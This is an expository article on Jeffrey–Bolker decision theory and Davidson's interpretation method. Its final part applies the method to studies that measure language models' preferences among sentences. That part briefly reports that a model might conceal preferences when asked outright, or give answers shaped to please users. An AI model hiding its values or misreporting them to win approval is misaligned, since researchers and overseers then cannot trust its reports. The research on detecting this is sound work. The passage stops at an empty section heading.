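Bolker also proved that the ranking usually does not determine a single set of credences. Suppose someone has applied for a job, and there are three possible worlds: the employer makes an offer, postpones the decision, or rejects the applicant. On one account, which we can call the even account, the applicant thinks an offer and a rejection are equally likely. On the hopeful account, they think an offer is three times as likely as a rejection, but they would find a rejection worse and an offer less exciting than on the even account.

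| News | Probability (even) | Desirability (even) | Probability (hopeful) | Desirability (hopeful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 2/3 |
| Offer or postponement | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.875 | 2/7 |
| Postponement | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Offer or rejection | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Postponement or rejection | 0.75 | −1/3 | 0.625 | −2/5 |
| Rejection | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

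Both accounts rank the news in the same order, with the same three-way tie in the middle. In each row, probability times desirability is the same on both accounts, so a higher credence makes up for a weaker desire. For a rejection, the formula gives odds of 1/3 on the even account and 1/7 on the hopeful one, or credences of 0.25 and 0.125. The formula is correct in both cases, but the ranking doesn't determine which desirabilities to put into it.

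The credences and desirabilities have to change together. Combining the even account's credences with the hopeful account's desirabilities would give "offer or rejection" a desirability of −2/3, below that of postponement. For this reason, the encyclopedia article *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* describes a rational agent's mental state as a set of probability–utility pairs, which an interpreter typically can't split into a set of probabilities and a separate set of utilities.

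The same change is possible however many propositions the agent ranks. With the tautology at 0, take any positive number $a$ and any number $c$ for which $1 + c\,\mathrm{des}(X)$ is positive for every proposition $X$. Then define

$$P'(X) = P(X)\,\bigl(1 + c\,\mathrm{des}(X)\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{des}'(X) = \frac{a\,\mathrm{des}(X)}{1 + c\,\mathrm{des}(X)}.$$

The hopeful account comes from the even one with $c = 0.5$ and $a = 1$. The new credence in the tautology is still 1, because its desirability is 0. The ranking stays the same because $\mathrm{des}'$ always rises when $\mathrm{des}$ does. If the tautology need not stay at 0, the general form is

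$$P' = P\,(c\,\mathrm{des} + d), \qquad \mathrm{des}' = \frac{a\,\mathrm{des} + b}{c\,\mathrm{des} + d},$$

where $ad - bc$ is positive, $c\,\mathrm{des} + d$ is positive for every proposition, and it equals 1 for the tautology.

With only three worlds, accounts that are not related in this way would also fit the applicant's ranking. Bolker showed that in a complete, atomless algebra, only accounts related in this way fit. Suppose the applicant also ranks ever finer cases of each result and finds all cases of the same result equally welcome. Every account that fits then gives postponement a credence of 0.5, but the credence in an offer could be anything between 0 and 0.5. *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), a University of Chicago dissertation, treats this lack of uniqueness as a formal statement of the general problem that observed behaviour does not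 settle which beliefs and desires an agent has.

### When the ranking determines the credences

The credences are unique if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower bound. Any $c$ other than 0 would then make $1 + c\,\mathrm{des}(X)$ negative for some proposition, and probabilities cannot be negative. For example, if $c$ is 0.001, the expression equals −1 for a proposition with a desirability of −2,000. If desirabilities are bounded on only one side, some nonzero values of $c$ still work.

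Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, thinks agents should never have unbounded preferences, because of problems like the St. Petersburg paradox. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and receives a prize with utility $2^n$ if the first heads comes on toss $n$. Each possible number of tosses adds $1/2^n \times 2^n = 1$ to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing would be worth as much as playing for certain.

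Other decision theories rule out unbounded utilities because of this paradox. According to Broome, Jeffrey's theory does not have to, because it does not let anyone construct the game by attaching chosen probabilities to chosen prizes. But the agent's credences must then keep the desirability of every proposition finite. Hájek finds it odd that someone's confidence about coin tosses should depend on the prizes. He also finds it implausible that all desirabilities are bounded, since every agent's credences would then be indeterminate on Jeffrey's theory.

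It is also hard to tell from a ranking whether the desirabilities are unbounded. A ranking with no best or worst proposition could still have bounded desirabilities, which come ever closer to 1 and −1 without reaching them. Jeffrey gave an exact condition for unboundedness, but Broome finds it hard to grasp intuitively.

### Adding comparisons of likelihood

Ramsey and Savage obtain unique credences by also using preferences among gambles as data. Joyce thinks this is a bad reason to return to their theories, because they need a pair of exactly matching prospects for any two events. The result of one prospect if the first event happens must be as good as the result of the other if the second event happens, and the two results must also be equally good if the events don't happen. When one event is wonderful and the other terrible, there may be no plausible pair.

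Joyce would instead have the agent rank propositions by how confident it is in them, as well as by how much it would welcome them. The confidence ranking must obey rules such as this one: if $X$ is at least as likely as $Y$, then "$X$ or $Z$" must be at least as likely as "$Y$ or $Z$" for any $Z$ incompatible with both. The two rankings must also agree wherever preferences reveal a difference in probability, as in the letter test. Joyce shows that only one probability function then fits both rankings. For the job applicant, a single comparison could be enough to choose between the even and hopeful accounts, since the hopeful account is wrong if the applicant considers an offer and a rejection equally likely.

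This remedy gives up on deriving the laws of probability from preferences alone. Joyce points out that an agent with bounded desirabilities could satisfy all of Bolker's axioms and still be more confident in $X$ than in $Y$ and more confident in not-$X$ than in not-$Y$. The laws of probability therefore have to be a separate requirement on belief. Joyce thinks they should be anyway, since a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely. The remedy also creates a practical problem for an interpreter, who has to get the comparisons of likelihood from something other than preferences. The obvious source is the agent's own report, which the interpreter then has to trust, as Yamin and colleagues do when they treat a model's stated probability as its credence.

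### Adding conditionals

Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, adds conditional propositions to the ranking. One such conditional is "if the employer does not postpone the decision, the applicant will get an offer". Learning it rules out a rejection but leaves the probability of postponement at one half. Learning "offer or postponement" also rules out a rejection, but makes postponement more likely than before. On Bradley's theory the desirability of a conditional is

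$$\mathrm{des}(\text{if } X \text{ then } Y) = P(X)\,\bigl(\mathrm{des}(X \land Y) - \mathrm{des}(X)\bigr).$$

Here $X$ is "offer or rejection", which has a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 0 on both accounts. The conditional therefore has a desirability of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on the even account and 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3 on the hopeful one. Suppose that news of a postponement would come by letter or by phone, and the applicant finds these equally likely and equally welcome. "Offer or postponement by phone" has a desirability of 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 on the even account and 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.4 on the hopeful one. The applicant should therefore be indifferent between this news and the conditional if the even account is right, but prefer this news if the hopeful one is.

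Bradley proves that a sufficiently rich ranking with conditionals determines the credences completely and the desirabilities except for their unit. But he has to assume that there are neutral propositions of credence one half, the same assumption that caused trouble for Ramsey. His proof also requires that, for any two propositions, some further condition could make one exactly as desirable as the other. For instance, some condition would have to make a death exactly as desirable as a good lunch. Joyce calls a similar assumption in an earlier version of Bradley's theory problematic. Bradley admits that the assumption is strong, but thinks it only makes the theorem easier to prove.

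The theory also includes Adams' Thesis, which equates a rational agent's credence in "if $X$ then $Y$" with its conditional probability of $Y$ given $X$. David Lewis and others showed that the thesis cannot hold in general if conditionals obey the same logic and laws of probability as other propositions. Many philosophers therefore rejected the thesis, but Bradley keeps it and gives conditionals a different logic.

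Bradley acknowledges that choices reveal attitudes to conditionals only indirectly. An interpreter would probably have to ask the agent about these attitudes in words, but Davidson, who built on Jeffrey's theory, wanted a method that would work before the interpreter knew what the agent's words meant.

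## How Davidson adds meaning to belief and desire

Ramsey's experimenter describes gambles to a subject, and Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions. Both methods assume that the experimenter already knows how the agent understands the options. Davidson thought this assumed too much, because we usually learn exactly what people want or believe by interpreting what they say. He observes in *Problems of Rationality* (2004) that the subject in a typical experiment in effect chooses between sentences, and the experimenter assumes that they both understand the sentences in the same way.

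Suppose a ticket pays a prize "if it rains on Saturday". The subject has a credence of 0.6 that some rain will fall and 0.3 that it will pour, but she doesn't count drizzle as rain. She therefore values the ticket exactly as much as a 30% chance of the prize. An experimenter who does count drizzle will conclude that her credence that any rain will fall is 0.3, when it is really 0.6, and more bets on the same sentence will seem to confirm this conclusion.

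### The Stanford experiments

Davidson knew the problem from his own laboratory work. As Suppes recalls in *Memories of Donald Davidson* (2006), he and Davidson began discussing how to measure expected utility in late 1953 or early 1954. Neither had run an experiment, so they recruited Siegel, then a graduate student in psychology at Stanford. Their ideas were close to Ramsey's, but Ramsey's conditions require infinitely many outcomes and an experiment can use only a few, so they worked out a finite version of the theory. They tested it in 1954, in experiments that included the die marked with nonsense syllables. Their report, *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, has separate theories for perfect and approximate measurement.

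In a follow-up experiment, Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, measured how much people valued outcomes other than money and used the results to predict their further choices. People do not always choose the same way when they face the same options again. Most economic theory did not account for this, but Davidson and Marschak (1958) addressed it in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*.

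Davidson later wrote that people in such tests are seldom perfectly consistent but rarely depart absurdly from the theory. He was more troubled that people's choices could depend on how the options were worded. When a subject chooses differently after the wording changes, the experimenter can't tell whether the subject's preferences are inconsistent or the subject takes the new wording to mean something different.

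Davidson nevertheless took two lessons from decision theory, according to Lepore and Ludwig's *Davidson*. The first is that a few formal conditions on a simple relation, such as preference, can define a powerful structure. The second is that this structure has no connection with the world until someone applies it to data. In 1958–59, W. V. Quine visited Stanford while finishing *Word and Object*, in which he imagines a translator who knows nothing about a speaker's meanings or attitudes and has only the speaker's verbal responses to the surroundings. Davidson's interpreter starts from almost the same position but must also discover the speaker's desires.

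### Preferring one sentence true

Davidson first based interpretation on the sentences a speaker holds true. Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on two unknowns, what the sentence means to the speaker and what the speaker believes, much as a choice depends on credence and utility. But this evidence doesn't show how confident the speaker is, which the interpreter needs to know to see what the speaker counts as evidence for what. It also has no direct connection with action, and an observer can hardly tell that someone assents to a sentence without assuming a lot about that person's purposes.

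Davidson therefore started from a different attitude in "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980) and "The Structure and Content of Truth" (1990): preferring that one sentence be true rather than another. This preference depends on what the sentences mean to the speaker, how likely the speaker thinks various states of the world are, and how welcome those states would be. An observer can know that someone has the preference without knowing any of these things. For example, a visitor who reads no Hungarian might see from a football supporter's face which of two Hungarian headlines the supporter would rather have true.

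The interpreter can't use Ramsey's method at this stage, because it requires knowing which of the speaker's sentences describe gambles. Jeffrey's theory has no gambles, but it deals with preferences among propositions, and anyone who knows which proposition a sentence expresses has already interpreted it. Davidson noticed that Jeffrey's calculations use only the way propositions are built with words like "not", "and" and "or". These words are truth-functional connectives, meaning that whether the whole sentence is true depends only on which of its parts are true. If the interpreter can identify the connectives, Jeffrey's method will work on sentences whose other words the interpreter doesn't yet understand.

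### Identifying "not both"

The interpreter looks for a single connective, the Sheffer stroke. The sentence $s \mid t$ means "not both $s$ and $t$", so it is false only when $s$ and $t$ are both true. The interpreter can use it to define all the other truth-functional connectives. "Not $s$" is $s \mid s$, "$s$ and $t$" is $(s \mid t) \mid (s \mid t)$, and "$s$ or $t$" is $(s \mid s) \mid (t \mid t)$.

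The test for the stroke comes from Jeffrey's theory, in which a sentence and its negation cannot both rank above a tautology or both rank below it. For example, if $s$ had a desirability of 2 and its negation 1, with the tautology at 0, Jeffrey's formula would put the odds on $s$ at −1/2, but odds cannot be negative.

To state this rule without assuming that the interpreter can recognize a negation or a tautology, Davidson writes both with the stroke. Let $T$ be the sentence $(t \mid u) \mid ((t \mid u) \mid (t \mid u))$. If the stroke means "not both", then $T$ means that $t \mid u$ and its negation are not both true, so it is a tautology. The rule becomes

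$$\text{if } \mathrm{des}(s) > \mathrm{des}(T), \text{ then } \mathrm{des}(T) \ge \mathrm{des}(s \mid s);$$

$$\text{if } \mathrm{des}(T) > \mathrm{des}(s), \text{ then } \mathrm{des}(s \mid s) \ge \mathrm{des}(T).$$

Suppose the interpreter has found a truth-functional expression that joins any two of the speaker's sentences into a third. Davidson claims that the expression must mean "not both" if the rule holds for all sentences $s$, $t$ and $u$, and if $s \mid s$ and $t \mid t$ differ in desirability for at least one pair. He credits Stig Kanger with showing that an earlier version of the test failed, and with refining this one.

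Suppose a farmer is indoors and speaks a language nobody else knows. It has two simple sentences, "Ruva" ($R$) and "Melo" ($M$), and an expression that joins two sentences into one. The interpreter can see only the order in which the farmer would prefer the sentences in the table to be true, and hopes to discover what is in the other two columns.

| Sentence, from most to least preferred | What it means to the farmer | Desirability |
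|---|---|---|
| $(R \mid M) \mid (R \mid M)$ | It is raining and the cow is in the barn | 4 |
| $R$ and $M$, tied | It is raining; the cow is in the barn | 2 |
| $(R \mid R) \mid (M \mid M)$ | It is raining or the cow is in the barn | 1.14 |
| $(R \mid M) \mid ((R \mid M) \mid (R \mid M))$ | A tautology | 0 |
| $R \mid R$ | It is not raining | −2 |
| $R \mid M$ | It is not both raining and the case that the cow is in | −2.4 |
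| $M \mid M$ | The cow is not in the barn | −6 |

A connective that joins two sentences has one of sixteen possible truth tables, and this ranking rules out fifteen of them. Eight of the tables would make $R \mid R$ and $M \mid M$ both tautologies or both contradictions. For instance, "if it is raining, it is raining" is true whatever the weather. The farmer would have to rank the two sentences equally if they were tautologies, and could not rank them if they were contradictions. Another four tables, including those for "and" and "or", would make $R \mid R$ equivalent to $R$, but the farmer ranks $R \mid R$ far below $R$.

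That leaves four candidates, and only "not both" fits the table. If $s \mid t$ meant "not $s$", the long sentence in the middle of the table would be equivalent to $R$ and tie with it. If it meant "not $t$", the long sentence would tie with $M \mid M$. If it meant "neither $s$ nor $t$", the long sentence would be a contradiction, which the farmer could not rank.

The argument against "neither … nor" depends on Jeffrey's refusal to give contradictions a desirability. If the farmer ranked contradictions equal to tautologies, perhaps because he saw neither as news, his preferences could satisfy Davidson's rule even if the connective meant "neither … nor". The test also works only if the speaker cares about something. Joyce's Buddhist, who has beliefs but no desires, would be indifferent between all sentences, so Davidson's interpreter would have no preferences to start from.

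A more serious difficulty is that the test treats logically equivalent sentences as equally desirable. Davidson concedes that his theory would be exactly true only of a perfect logician. People whose choices vary with the wording of the options may rank equivalent sentences differently, and then the interpreter may find no expression that passes the test. Davidson had criticized decision theory for ignoring how subjects understand the words, yet his own method identifies its first logical word by assuming that, when compounds of the same sentences are logically equivalent, differences in wording don't affect how subjects rank them. He answers that an interpreter has no alternative. He tolerates small lapses, but argues that if a speaker's attitudes departed from rationality in great or obvious ways, nobody could make sense of attributing beliefs and desires to that speaker.

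### Finding the degrees of belief

Once the interpreter can recognize negations and tautologies, they can begin to infer how confident the farmer is from his preferences. "Ruva" and "Melo" are equally good news, but the negation of "Melo" is much worse news than the negation of "Ruva". Since the values of a sentence and its negation must balance at 0 when weighted by their probabilities, the farmer must think the negation of "Melo" is less likely, so he is more confident of "Melo" than of "Ruva". Davidson states the general rule that if two sentences tie above the tautology, the speaker has less credence in the one whose negation ranks higher.

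The order of these few sentences doesn't show how much more confident he is. With enough further sentences to compare, Jeffrey's theory yields numbers for the desirabilities, and his odds formula gives a credence of 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5 for "Ruva" and 6/(2 + 6) = 0.75 for "Melo". The interpreter now has a degree of belief and a desirability for every sentence, but still doesn't know that either sentence is about rain or cows.

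### From degrees of belief to meanings

The interpreter now watches how the farmer's credences change with his surroundings. If the farmer's credence in "Ruva" rises almost to 1 when he opens the door on a wet day and falls almost to 0 on a dry one, the interpreter can guess that "Ruva", when the farmer says it, is true if and only if it is raining near him at the time. Davidson's example is a speaker whose confidence in "The coffee is ready" rises when the coffee is ready and falls when it isn't.

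Davidson wants a theory of truth for the whole language, modeled on those the logician Alfred Tarski created for formal languages. For every sentence, the theory must imply a statement of the conditions under which that sentence is true, such as "'La neige est blanche' is true if and only if snow is white". Since a language has infinitely many sentences, these statements have to follow from a finite list of rules for words and for ways of combining them. Lepore and Ludwig give the example of a rule that the German word "rot" is true of something if and only if that thing is red. Tarski wanted to define truth for languages he already understood. Davidson instead took truth as understood and used the theory to say what sentences mean.

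Davidson suggests that, after identifying the connectives, the interpreter looks for words like "all" and "some", and for the sign of identity. Someone who accepts "$a$ is $b$" and "$a$ is $F$" will normally accept "$b$ is $F$", whatever $F$ means. The interpreter then turns to words for observable things, where tense and words like "this" connect a sentence to a time and an object. Theoretical words come last, and the interpreter interprets them using conditional probabilities, which show what the speaker would count as evidence.

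This works only if the farmer is usually right about the weather at his own door. If he could be wrong about it every time, "Ruva" could equally mean that it is dry. Davidson therefore adopts Quine's principle of charity, under which an interpreter assumes that a speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent and mostly true by the interpreter's own standards. He prefers agreement on general laws to agreement on particular cases, and agreement on what anyone can see to agreement on what is hidden.

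Even with charity, the interpreter must decide which cause of a belief determines its content. A lion causes a belief about lions, but so do the light that travels from it to the eye and the signals in the optic nerve. Davidson picks the nearest cause that affects both the speaker and the interpreter. They share no light rays or nerve signals, but they can both see the lion and each other's reactions to it.

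The interpreter must also distinguish a false belief from an unfamiliar meaning. When a learner points to a bull and says "That's a cow", she may have mistaken the bull for a cow, or she may use "cow" for both animals. The interpreter can't tell which from that sentence alone. But if she also accepts "That's an udder" in front of cows and usually rejects it in front of bulls, the interpreter can begin to work out how she classifies the animals. This is why Davidson wanted the interpreter to know the speaker's degrees of belief and which sentences she treats as evidence for others, not only which sentences she accepts.

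### When the credences are not unique

Jeffrey's theory usually allows many pairs of credences and desirabilities to fit one ranking. For example, applying the transformation from the previous section to the farmer, with $c = -0.2$, gives a second pair that preserves the whole order in the table.

| The farmer's credence that | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| it is raining | 0.5 | 0.3 |
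| the cow is in the barn | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| the cow is in the barn, given that it is raining | 0.75 | 0.25 |

On the first account the farmer considers rain irrelevant to where the cow is, while on the second he considers it strong evidence that she is out. Watching him learn that it is raining doesn't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict the same preferences afterwards if he updates by the rules of probability.

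Davidson welcomed this looseness. He thought it resembled the indeterminacy of interpretation, in which an interpreter can change the meanings assigned to a speaker's words, within limits, by making compensating changes in the speaker's beliefs. He compared that indeterminacy to the choice between grams and ounces. The comparison understates the difference here, because switching between the two accounts changes whether the farmer thinks the cow is probably in and whether he treats rain as evidence about her, while converting grams to ounces never changes which of two objects is heavier. Since Davidson uses relations of evidence to interpret words that have no direct link to observation, the choice of account could affect what those words mean.

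Sentences like "Ruva" are easier to interpret, because a credence of exactly 0 or 1 is the same on every account. An interpreter who sees the farmer become certain of "Ruva" whenever rain hits his face can ignore the transformation. Charity helps somewhat with the other sentences, since it favors the first account if the interpreter knows of no reason why rain should keep a cow out of a barn. Joyce's remedy would settle the matter more directly, but it requires the interpreter to know which of two sentences the farmer finds more likely, which adds a second attitude to the evidence.

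### Whether anyone can observe the preferences

The whole method depends on knowing which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true. Lepore and Ludwig note that Davidson assumes behavior alone can ultimately reveal a speaker's attitudes to the truth of sentences. But the obvious ways of finding out seem to require the interpreter to understand the speaker already. The interpreter can ask the farmer which sentence he would rather have true only by knowing how to put the question in his language, and even offering to make one of the sentences true requires knowing what would make it true. Davidson had raised much the same difficulty about assent.

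Davidson admits that preferring-true is a complicated psychological concept that nobody could define in physical terms, but he defends it in two ways. First, it is a relation between a person and two sentences that holds however an observer describes them, so the interpreter can record it by the sounds of the sentences alone. Second, the interpreter can use the theory to detect a bad test of preference. Measuring length assumes that "longer than" is transitive, so a procedure whose results broke this rule would not be measuring length. Similarly, Davidson expects that if the interpreter starts with the wrong way of detecting preference, the results will make no sense and the interpreter will have to try another.

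This reply deals with a test that gives haphazard results, but not with every mistake. Suppose the interpreter mistakes the farmer's frowns for smiles and records all his preferences backwards. The reversed ranking still passes the test for "not both", because the rule treats sentences above and below the tautology alike. It also yields the same credences, because changing the sign of both desirabilities in the odds formula leaves their ratio unchanged. The interpreter would translate "Ruva" and "Melo" correctly but wrongly conclude that the farmer wants drought and a missing cow.

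To discover the error, the interpreter must ask whether these desires make sense for a farmer, and whether they fit with his going out every evening to bring the cow in. Davidson would allow this, since he held that understanding people requires finding many of their values intelligible, as well as their beliefs. But the interpreter is then relying on the farmer's actions and on assumptions about what people want, in addition to the pattern of preferences among sentences.

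## Applying Davidson's method to language models' rankings of sentences

An experimenter can ask a language model which of two sentences it would rather have true, and can repeat the question thousands of times. Davidson's interpreter had no easy way to find this out about a speaker. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models about 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "A famous athlete sets a new world record". They presented two descriptions at a time as observations about the world and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer "A" or "B". Their question is close to Davidson's, and they treat each sentence as news, as Jeffrey does.

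### From answers to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues generally asked each question ten times with the options in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a noisy choice rule named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. On this rule, the utility of an outcome $x$ varies from one occasion to the next around a mean $\mu(x)$ with variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ depends on the difference between their means, $d$, and on the sum of their variances, $v$:

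$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{v}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the agent chooses $x$ about 84% of the time. Five hundred outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, so the software mainly selected pairs with similar fitted means and few earlier comparisons.

The larger models' answers fitted this description well. When Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes, the largest models preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$ less than 1% of the time. The larger the model, the more accurately its fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that language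 models have developed value systems.

Their most controversial result came from having models compare outcomes involving different numbers of people from different countries. They fitted $U(N) = a\ln N + b$ to the utility of $N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, one Japanese life appeared to have the same utility as about ten American lives. Because the curves are logarithmic, a modest difference in utility can correspond to a large ratio of lives. If $a$ is 0.5 for both countries, a gap of 1.15 between the curves gives a ratio of $e^{1.15/0.5}$, or about 10.

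Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result came from forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives from the same 11 countries on two rating scales. It favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but on a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

The experiment shows that the ranking depends on whether the model can decline to rank. It doesn't show that GPT-4o is indifferent, because a model trained to avoid comparing the worth of nationalities would also choose the midpoint every time. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model might deny such preferences if asked outright. An interpreter with only these two sets of answers can't tell whether the forced choices reveal a preference the model otherwise conceals or create one it wouldn't otherwise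 have.

### Accurate rankings that do not affect effort

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models try harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, in four domains: the lives of people of different religions, the lives of people from different countries, animal lives, and political policies. They held out 5% of the pairs in each domain. The fitted utilities predicted the models' choices on these pairs with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and no model scored below 0.889 in any domain. Some of these choices were easy to predict, since the models almost always preferred saving more members of the same group to saving fewer. But accuracy still averaged 0.921 for policies, where the options didn't involve numbers of lives.

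The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries without seeing the promises.

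| Comparison | How often the first version won, excluding ties | Model–task combinations with a clear effect in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, or no such instruction | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" in the description of the model's role | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The effort instruction worked, which shows that the models could do better and that the judges could tell when they did. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays had no effect either. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model.

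A low credence that the sponsor will pay could also explain the result. The expected gain from making an effort is the increase in the chance of winning, times the credence that the sponsor will pay, times the utility of what the sponsor would fund. A model that gave almost no credence to the sponsor's promise would therefore have little reason to work harder for a thousand lives than for one. In another of the study's comparisons, entries written with the promise of a harmful outcome won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no promise. This counts somewhat against the explanation, because it shows that what the sponsor would fund affected the models' writing. But harmful content might affect their writing for reasons unrelated to whether they expect the sponsor to pay.

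Other evidence is mixed. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences among entities affected their behavior. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, these preferences matched the models' donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences fitted to models' answers also did not predict some outcomes of games, most consistently how much money the models won for themselves. Davidson started from preferences between sentences partly because preference is connected with action, but these results show that an interpreter can't assume that connection holds in a language model.

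Even if a ranking did guide action, it wouldn't separate credence from utility. In a comparison across countries, Qwen3.6 Plus, one of the models Zhou and Ackerman tested, gave its highest utilities to saving 60 people from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia or Yemen, and its lowest to saving one person from Finland, Norway or the United Kingdom. Apart from the difference in numbers, this ranking could reflect a higher value placed on lives in poorer countries, or a belief that people there are less likely to get treatment any other way. Ranking separate outcomes can't distinguish these explanations.

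### A test with compound sentences

To obtain credences, Davidson's method needs rankings of sentences together with their negations and the "or" sentences built from them. The closest test in *Utility Engineering* uses what the paper calls implicit lotteries, such as "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028," which is in effect a long "or" sentence about individual candidates. Mazeika and colleagues found that this sentence's utility was roughly the average of the utilities of the candidates' victories, weighted by their probabilities, as Jeffrey's averaging rule requires. More capable models generally came closer to this average on such lotteries. But the comparison needs the probabilities as an input, whereas Davidson wanted to derive them from the ranking. No published study appears to have run Davidson's full test on a language model.

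Suppose an experimenter tells a model about a new vaccine. Let $A$ be "Regulators first approve the vaccine in 2028" and $B$ be "Regulators first approve the vaccine in 2029". These can't both be true, and both may be false. The experimenter asks the model to compare $A$, $B$, "$A$ or $B$", the negation of each, and a tautology such as "$A$ or not $A$", using every pair in both orders. If the model's preferences fit Jeffrey's theory, then:

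- "$A$ or $B$" must rank between $A$ and $B$, or tie with both if they tie.
- $A$ and "not $A$" must fall on opposite sides of the tautology, or tie with it if the model is indifferent to whether $A$ is true. The same holds for the other sentences and their negations.
- All tautologies must tie, including "$B$ or not $B$".

These rules assume that the model gives each of the sentences some probability of being true. The experimenter then subtracts the tautology's fitted utility from all the others, so that the tautology is at 0, and applies Jeffrey's odds formula in the form

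$$P(A) = \frac{-\mathrm{des}(\neg A)}{\mathrm{des}(A)-\mathrm{des}(\neg A)}.$$

The table shows invented results that pass the test.

| Sentence | Fitted utility | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in 2028 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Approval in 2028 or 2029 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Approval in 2029 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Tautology | 0 | 1 |
| Not in 2029 | −0.67 | 0.75 |
| Not in 2028 | −2 | 0.75 |
| In neither year | −4 | 0.5 |

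For approval in 2028, the formula gives 2 / (6 + 2) = 0.25. The credence of 0.5 in "2028 or 2029" comes from a separate calculation, 4 / (4 + 4), so the experimenter can check that it equals the sum of the credences in the two years. A second check uses where the utility of "2028 or 2029" falls between the utilities of the two years. The averaging rule gives the ratio of the credence in 2028 to the credence in 2029 as (4 − 2) / (6 − 4) = 1, which agrees with the equal credences in the table.

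A model could get the order right and still fail these checks. If "2028 or 2029" had a utility of 5 and nothing else changed, it would still rank between its parts. But the averaging rule would give approval in 2028 three times the probability of approval in 2029, while the odds formula would still give them equal probabilities.

As with the job applicant, the order alone fits more than one set of credences. Credences of 0.1 in 2028, 0.2 in 2029 and 0.7 in neither, with utilities of 15, 2.5 and −2.86, would put all seven sentences in the same order. How often the model chooses each sentence over another might distinguish this alternative account from the one in the table. In the table, the gap between "2028" and "2028 or 2029" is the same size as the gap between the tautology and "not in 2028". On the alternative account, the first gap is five times as large as the second, so the model should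 choose more consistently between the first pair. This inference works only if the randomness in the model's choices follows the Thurstonian rule. Joyce's remedy would be to ask the model which year is more likely, since the account in the table makes them equally likely and the alternative makes 2029 twice as likely as 2028.

The tautology may be awkward to use in practice, because a model might treat it as a strange or defective option. The online post *do llms have stable preferences* follows Anthropic's practice of rating the option to opt out of a task at 0. That is a convenient reference point for comparing models, but it can't replace the tautology here, because opting out may be better or worse than what the model expects to happen. A tautology leaves all the model's expectations unchanged.

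### Text, approval and truth

A model may pick "Regulators approve the vaccine" because it favors cheerful text or because it has learned that users like that answer. In either case, the choice would not show that the model prefers the sentence to be true.

Compound sentences can help to rule out a liking for certain words. "Regulators approve the vaccine" and "Regulators do not approve the vaccine" share almost all their words but should fall on opposite sides of the tautology. The experimenter can also change what the model knows without changing the sentence. If the model reads a reliable announcement that regulators approved the vaccine in 2028, the sentence reporting this is no longer news, and on Jeffrey's theory it should tie with the tautology. If it stays near the top, the model's answers reflect something other than desirability in Jeffrey's sense, perhaps a taste for the text or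 the ordinary sense of "prefer", in which people can prefer something they already have.

Researchers face a similar problem when they look inside a model. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict utilities from a model's internal activity. The online post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* points out that if a model prefers math problems, such a probe might only be detecting whether something is a math problem. The post proposes changing the context so that the model's preferences change, then checking whether the probe's predictions change too.

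Ruling out a wish for approval is harder, because a model could play the part of a good assistant perfectly coherently. When Mazeika and colleagues instructed a model to answer as various American politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump 0.13. A model can therefore produce distinct and recognizable sets of preferences for people it is only imitating. The experimenter may still be able to learn about credences. If the model ranked the vaccine sentences very differently in different roles, but every ranking gave a credence of about 0.25 in the vaccine's approval in 2028, that credence would be unlikely to belong to just one of the roles, although the utilities would remain in doubt.

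### Order and wording

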